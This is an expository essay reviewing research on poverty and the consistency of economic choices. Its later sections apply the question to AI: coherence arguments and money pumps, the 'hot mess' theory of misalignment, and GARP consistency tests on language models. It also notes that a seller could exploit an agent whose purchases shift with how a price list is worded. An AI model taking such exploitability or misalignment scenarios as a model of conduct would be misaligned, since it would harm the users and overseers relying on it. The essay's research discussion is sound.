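The most direct test of whether a shortage of cash makes people's choices inconsistent is *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016). The researchers surveyed 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less, randomly assigning each person to receive the survey shortly before or shortly after payday. About half had no wealth apart from their homes. The before-payday and after-payday groups differed in their cash, bank balances and spending.

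In the larger of two rounds run by Carvalho and colleagues, participants made investment choices like those in the Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues. The typical person started the survey 6.3 days before payday in one group and 2.6 days after it in the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in how consistent their choices were, either about risk or about payments over time. They also did about equally well on the cognitive tests.

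This null result is informative because the sample was large. If the scores of the 2,723 people in the larger round varied as much as the Dutch scores, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points on the CCEI. It would almost certainly have detected a difference of 2.7 points, the size suggested by the harvest calculation. However, an American payday changes people's finances less than an Indian harvest does.

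People did show more *present bias* before payday when they divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment. Present bias means giving extra weight to what you can have immediately, and it can make people inconsistent over time. For example, someone may plan to save next month's money and then spend it when it arrives. But when the choice was between a shorter survey soon and a longer one later, people were no more present-biased before payday than after. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that people took the earlier money because they were short of cash, and that their patience had probably not changed.

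*Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that the groups compared were not distinct enough to show the effects of scarcity. Nearly half of the people in the larger round had two paydays during the month. For someone who gets paid every two weeks, a week before one payday is also a week after the last. Participants also knew when their money would arrive, so they did not face the uncertainty that many poor people do.

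The blurring would weaken any effect but probably not hide a large one. Even if the comparison were uninformative for people with two paydays, the study would still have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.7 points among the rest. The two groups in the larger round also differed significantly in financial anxiety, so the timing did affect how people felt about money.

Mani and colleagues reanalysed the cognitive test scores by how far from payday people answered, and argue that mental strain increases as payday approaches. This loses part of the benefit of random assignment, because participants chose when to answer within the period allowed. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that someone who puts a survey off until the last day may be less organised to begin with. Their reanalysis concerns cognitive function, so it has little bearing on the result for consistency.

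### Trading household goods in Zambia

Being poorer may even make some decisions more rational. In *Poor and Rational*, Fehr, Fink and Jack (2022) gave Zambian farmers one of two household items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. The study included 3,059 farmers over 14 months, according to a project summary of the same name (2022).

Suppose the items are a cup and a packet of salt. If each farmer receives one at random, about half will get the item they like less and should trade it. Fehr reports in *Poverty, Seasonal Scarcity and Exchange Asymmetries* that only 34% traded. This tendency to keep whatever one has is called the *endowment effect*. If the other farmers traded whenever they held the item they liked less, about 32% of all farmers must have been set on keeping whichever item they received. A farmer who would keep either item has no fixed ranking of the two,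 unless she finds trading a nuisance.

The endowment effect was smaller when farmers had less money. In a 2020 version of their paper, Fehr and colleagues compared richer and poorer farmers, different seasons, and farmers whose finances differed because of a randomised trial. The third comparison provides the strongest evidence because the differences in money were random.

Changes in cognitive performance didn't account for the result. Fehr and colleagues think poor farmers traded more readily because a missed trade mattered more to them. The study's registry entry, *The Endowment Effect*, reports that farmers also traded more when the researchers raised the items' market value. In the logistic model of random error, doubling the importance of a choice can reduce the error rate from 27% to 12%.

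Trading rates would also move closer to 50% if poverty distracted farmers so much that they chose at random. The endowment effect would then shrink even though their decisions had got worse. The effect of market value makes this less likely, since people should choose less randomly when more is at stake. But trading rates alone can't distinguish careful choices from careless ones, and a budget experiment with the same farmers would have been a better test of consistency.

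### Framing effects and decoys

Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan reported in *Scarcity Frames Value* (2015) that some framing effects were weaker among poorer people. Many people will cross town to save £10 on a £30 radio but not on a £300 television, although the £10 buys the same things either way. Someone who is short of money is more likely to think about what else the £10 could buy, and so to treat the two savings alike.

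FORRT's online replication record lists one failed and one successful replication of *Scarcity Frames Value*. O'Donnell and colleagues ran the failed one, and their corrected estimate was a correlation of 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.22. This result is inconclusive because, with about 200 participants, they would have missed a true correlation of 0.15 roughly four times in ten.

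*Economic Status and Decision-Making Behavior* suggests the opposite. It tested people with *decoys*, which are inferior options that make another option look better. For example, a cinema might sell a small popcorn for £3 and a large for £6, then add a medium for £5.90. Hardly anyone wants the medium, but it makes the large look like a bargain. Someone who switches from small to large because of it contradicts her ranking of the two.

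In a large online sample, people with lower incomes were more susceptible to decoys and took longer to decide. A smaller experiment gave a weaker result in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. These comparisons are between different people, so differences in education or cognitive ability could explain the results. Poorer people might also think carefully about what £10 is worth and still be swayed by a decoy, in which case poverty would make some choices more consistent and others less.

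### Paying people sooner or giving them more

Researchers can also test the hypothesis by relieving people's money worries. Kaur and co-authors (2025) studied the effects of paying workers their wages early. Crawford and Pless report that relieving manufacturing workers' financial worries raised their productivity by reducing distraction. This supports the idea that worry takes up attention, but a more productive worker doesn't necessarily make more consistent choices. Crawford and Pless suggest that worry may have the opposite effect in shops, where anxious Danish households chose more efficiently.

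Mani and colleagues also describe experiments with the timing of payments. In a Chicago pilot, low-income workers who received part of their tax credit in advance instalments borrowed less and reported less financial stress. In preliminary data from Vancouver, homeless people used fewer drugs when their monthly welfare cheque came in two halves. These results don't show that people's choices became more consistent. The workers, for example, may have borrowed less just because they had money when a bill arrived.

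No published trial of unconditional cash transfers appears to have scored recipients' choices with GARP. The Malawi programme came closest, because it gave girls a small allowance and paid their school fees. The tenth graders received the same support but did not become more consistent.

### Short-term strain and long-term deprivation

Being short of money for a few days or weeks probably explains very little of the Dutch link between wealth and consistency. The payday study found no effect on consistency, and the Zambian farmers' decisions seem to have improved when they had less. Most of the Dutch households also had substantial wealth, so few of them can have been worried about money before payday.

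Strain may matter more for decisions people make in a crisis. Icelandic borrowers took out high-cost loans when they had especially little cash, and low-paid American employees were more likely to choose dominated health plans. Distraction could have contributed to both, but so could a lack of alternatives or a poor understanding of insurance.

Years of poverty could have effects that a week of being short of money doesn't. Carvalho and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to a permanent change in income. For example, someone who has never had savings has had little practice investing, which could lower her score on an investment task even when she isn't worried about money.

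A small effect of wealth on consistency would be enough to explain the whole Dutch link. After the other adjustments, the correlation between the two was only about 0.1. If wealth caused all of it, a household one standard deviation richer would be about 1.3 points more consistent. Even the payday study could easily have missed an effect that small, and it tested a much smaller and briefer change in people's finances.

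Childhood poverty is at least as plausible an explanation as current poverty. Mani and colleagues cite research suggesting that it may hinder brain development and reduce cognitive ability in adults. Poor children may also go to worse schools, and the Malawi trial is some evidence that better schooling raises consistency. A woman who grew up poor could therefore choose less consistently at 50 and also have less wealth, because she earned less and inherited nothing. In her case, neither current wealth nor consistency would be affecting the other. Adjusting for income and education would remove only part of this link, and giving her money at 50 might not make her choices more consistent.

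Comparing lottery winners with losers would help separate the effects of current wealth from those of childhood. Among people who bought the same number of tickets, chance decides who wins, so winners and losers should have had similar childhoods. If the prizes raised winners' wealth by about one standard deviation, a study would need roughly 1,600 winners and 1,600 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point difference in consistency.

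## What the success of inconsistent people implies for artificial agents

Most people violate GARP within a few dozen choices, yet people run companies, do science and win elections. Their success seems to be evidence against the forecast that training and competition will make capable machines consistent.

### Why theorists expect consistent machines

Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, gave the example of someone who wastes money on taxis because they have circular preferences over three Californian cities. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats the example, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

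*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) sets out the forecast as an explicit argument. An agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. *Independence* means that a preference between two options doesn't change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. *Continuity* rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. According to the argument, an agent that breaks any of these axioms is open to something like a money pump. Developers will put enormous effort into making advanced systems competent, and a competent system doesn't let others drain its resources, so advanced systems will satisfy the axioms.

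Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways inconsistent agents could become consistent or be replaced by consistent ones. An agent might notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, its designers might revise them during training, or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and later takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership worse than the original, so both the user and the developer have a reason to change the program.

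### Objections to the argument

Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. In Grace's version of his argument, a creature twitching on the ground is perfectly rational under a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Likewise, the assistant program's utility function might have favoured that exact series of gym contracts. If no behaviour is ruled out, we learn nothing about what a machine will do from knowing that it will maximise expected utility.

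Grace replies that a machine should be judged by the preferences it really has, not the ones an observer could invent for it. If the program is built to get good memberships and save money, the gym deal is a failure by that standard, and correcting it will probably produce a thriftier version of the same program. Similarly, a machine that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring some elaborate sequence of trades. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires knowing the machine's preferences from some source other than its choices. GARP tests avoid the problem by assuming that only the quantities chosen matter.

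Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Part of the dispute is about completeness. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in London against one in Rome, even with £100 added to the London salary. If she swaps London plus £100 for Rome, then Rome for London without the £100, she has lost £100. But she can avoid the loss without ranking the jobs, by never accepting an offer worse than one she has already given up. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works anyway, at least for predicting how machines behave.

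Bales finds a clearer gap in the argument for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid some disaster whether the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.001%. That looks strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, so it isn't a money pump.

Bales doubts that machines would become fully consistent even if violating any axiom exposed them to a money pump, because the benefits are small and there are real drawbacks. An exploiter has to know the machine's preferences and have something to trade. Someone in that position can probably cheat a consistent machine too, by lying to it or by knowing more about the market. Developers might therefore do better to teach the machine about finance than to remove its last few contradictions. Calculating expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world also takes more computing power than any machine could have.

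A machine that designs its own successor may have a reason to pass on its inconsistent preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor has to lose one of these preferences, and might end up preferring A to C. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which would leave it worse off by the original machine's preferences.

Bales concludes that machines will face real but limited pressure to be consistent. This pressure should make them approximately consistent, especially in situations they often encounter or where someone is likely to exploit them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly predicts that AI systems will face some pressure to become coherent but won't necessarily become so.

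### How far the comparison with people holds

Grace concedes that the pressure hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that this may be weak evidence about machines, because engineers have quickly got computers to do things that evolution took far longer to achieve. Evolution may also have favoured some apparent incoherence, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal. Whether human success is a good guide to machines depends on how similar their situations are.

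An inconsistency is more worth fixing when it affects more choices. A woman who overpays by 1p on each of 20 purchases a day loses 20p a day, which isn't worth an afternoon of her time to fix. If copies of one artificial agent make the same mistake a million times a day, they lose £10,000 a day, and the developer can correct all of them at once. The developer has much more reason to act, even though the share of spending wasted may be the same.

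Copying also makes exploitation more profitable. A trader who finds circular preferences in one person can take money only from that person, but a trick that works on a popular model may work on every copy. Bales notes that access to a machine's code could make some kinds of exploitation easier. Arkes and colleagues found no published case of anyone being continually exploited through circular preferences, but that should reassure us little about machines that outsiders can test thousands of times in private.

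Inconsistent people may do well partly because rules and defaults protect them. Dutch pensions depend mostly on earnings and family structure, so a person who handles budget problems badly can still retire comfortably. Many countries let shoppers cancel online orders. Default options can also protect people from their own choices, though at the firm Handel studied, the default kept some employees in a dominated health plan. An artificial agent that buys groceries for a family may benefit from the same consumer law, but one that trades with professional investors will have less protection. To the extent that people do well because of these protections, their success doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless without them. Developers could add other protections, such as spending limits, which would reduce the losses and therefore the pressure to fix the agent's inconsistent preferences.

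Competition gives the sceptics some of their best evidence. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet their companies survive in ruthless markets. Democracies also compete with other states, even though one government often reverses the last one's decisions. Boards face more competition than households do, so their survival suggests that an agent can be open to exploitation in theory and still do well. But a board that refuses to reopen settled questions never acts on the whole cycle of preferences. The example may therefore show only that inconsistency does little harm when an agent has good procedures.

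Competition between AI products could be even harsher, since customers can switch in minutes. But customers pay for results, so they will choose the system that writes better software even if it is less consistent. Competition will therefore remove contradictions only where they affect the work.

People and artificial agents differ in how well their errors can be noticed and repaired, which weakens the comparison between them. A shopper rarely checks this month's receipts against last month's. People do correct some inconsistencies when experimenters point them out or when they lose money by them, so the ones that remain may mostly do little harm or be hard to notice. A developer can record every choice a machine makes, search the record for contradictions and retrain the machine, although deciding which of two conflicting preferences to keep is much harder than finding the conflict.

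The comparison also assumes that people's success is evidence of how much their inconsistency harms them. A delivery company that owns the only bridge across a river will make money even if its drivers take absurd routes, so its profits don't show that routes are unimportant. Humans may likewise have outdone other animals through language and cooperation, and might have done better still with more consistent preferences. Comparing people with each other is a better test. In the Dutch data, more consistent people were somewhat richer, although cognitive ability could explain much or all of the difference. If any of the link is causal, people succeed despite their inconsistency. But no comparison between people can show what an agent far more consistent than any of them would gain.

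The success of inconsistent people is therefore good evidence that an agent can be capable without being consistent, but it is much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that developers will gradually remove the inconsistencies that cost them money.

### Are smarter agents less coherent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, goes further than the sceptics above and proposes that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent, which he calls the *hot mess theory*. To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of them with experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, living things, well-known humans and human organisations. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, including how well a single fixed utility function would explain each one's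 behaviour. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. They agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood that question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

He also raises probably the most serious problem with it, which is that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because we understand fewer of its reasons. An observer who doesn't know about the adviser's three classrooms makes the same mistake about her. The theory has some support beyond opinion, since Bales cites research in which many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. He suggests that intelligent agents make finer distinctions and so have more ways to contradict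 themselves. Someone who can tell 50 wines apart has more chances to form circular preferences than someone who can only tell red from white.

Even if the hot mess theory is right, a less coherent agent could be more powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly an agent's capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 90% of them coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with 100 units that applies only half coherently has an effectiveness of 50. Jakub therefore argues in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that the important question is how much influence a system has on the world, not how coherent it is. A comment on the piece adds that a pattern among living things may not carry over to AI, because developers make AI very differently from how humans and animals came about.

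### Splitting a model's errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave language models, the systems behind chatbots, the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error.

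Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. They therefore also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were more incoherent.

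The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

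Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found that averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

The study's measure of inconsistency is based on variance, so it differs from the kind that GARP detects. A model that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A every time it is asked has no variance, while a model with one fixed ranking that occasionally slips can have errors that come entirely from variance. The study is therefore better evidence about whether models' errors are random or systematic than about whether their choices fit a single ranking.

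The LessWrong user RobertM makes a related complaint in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, which is that error-incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has 0.5 of each. The larger model's answers vary much less, but its error-incoherence is 50% instead of 20%. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. For the Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of five groups of questions.

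One co-author of the paper replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, apologised for sloppy wording in the blog post about the paper but defended its findings. He agrees that the relationship between coherence and model size is complex, but says the relationship with task length is extremely robust. He adds that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but do little to influence how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. If so, the pressure that Grace describes affects coherence only indirectly.

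The result for task length may also be flawed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that it may reflect the questions rather than the models. If a short argument can make only one answer to a question look plausible, but longer arguments can do so for three, long attempts will produce more varied answers whoever makes them. The critique disputes the idea that longer reasoning makes a model erratic, but not the correlation. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that a single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

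The link with task length is the more useful finding for forecasting, because developers want machines to do longer tasks. It needs to be replicated on newer models, since those in the study date from 2025.

### Consistency tests on language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the same budget problems to 347 Americans and to GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Each problem was to divide 100 points between two investments, between payments today and in a month, between oneself and a stranger, or between meat and tomatoes. Each of these four sets had 25 decisions, and the researchers ran each set 100 times with GPT-3.5.

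*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than the human participants'. Making its answers more random didn't change this. But its scores fell significantly when the researchers gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were identical. They also fell when the model had to pick from 11 listed options instead of naming any division.

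GPT-3.5 is now far behind the best models, so its result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows how little a high consistency score proves. The model was more consistent than most people, though much less capable than they are at planning or running a business. It could have got a near-perfect score by splitting every budget equally. *Revealed Rationality* also points out that the test used only two goods and few budgets, and that richer tests might find more violations. It cites Wen's finding that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

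In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and co-authors study preferences over a much wider range of outcomes. They had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. They conclude that the models have coherent value systems, and that coherence increases with scale. This doesn't necessarily contradict the hot mess theory, because the two projects measure different things. A larger model could have a more stable ranking of outcomes and still make mostly random errors on hard tasks.

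It is less certain that these utilities would guide what a model does. The models were stating preferences, and a model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked might not follow that ranking during a long programming job. Fitting utilities to many answers to the same question can also hide inconsistency among those answers, just as the adviser's overall choice rates hid the reasons for each choice.

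More recent work finds limited consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested several models against six conditions, including transitivity and completeness. The models were coherent about the economic content of a choice, such as an investment's average return and risk, but less reliable at ignoring irrelevant features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision. It adds that the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, and it isn't obvious that a language model answering prompts fits that description.

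If rewording a price list changes what a machine buys, a seller can exploit the machine without finding a cycle in its preferences. A test that uses the same wording throughout won't detect this weakness, and the machine may get a perfect score.

### Does consistency make a model better at its work?

None of these experiments tests whether making a model more consistent improves its performance. *Utility Engineering* comes closest, because larger models are more coherent and better at most tasks. But they also have more training data and computing power, and those differences could explain the better performance, just as other differences could explain a gap between rich and poor countries. GPT-3.5's scores suggest that consistency, at least on simple budget problems, requires little general ability.

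*GARP-EFM* (2026) links a model's performance to the consistency of the choices it was trained on. It trained a forecasting model on invented consumers whose choices always satisfied GARP, then gave it the first 35 of each real person's 50 decisions and had it predict the other 15. *Revealed Rationality* reports that training on consistent choices substantially improved the forecasts, even though most of the real people violated GARP. This suggests that utility maximisation is a useful approximation of how people choose, but it doesn't show that a machine whose own choices are consistent gets more done.

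The feedback trial suggested for bank customers would be easier to run on two copies of a model, because the copies would start out identical. Researchers could vary the wording of the options and compare the copies on long tasks such as writing software or managing a budget. If the more consistent copy finished more tasks or wasted less money, developers would have a reason to train for consistency. If it did no better, any pressure toward consistency would have to come from elsewhere, such as from outsiders who exploit the contradictions.
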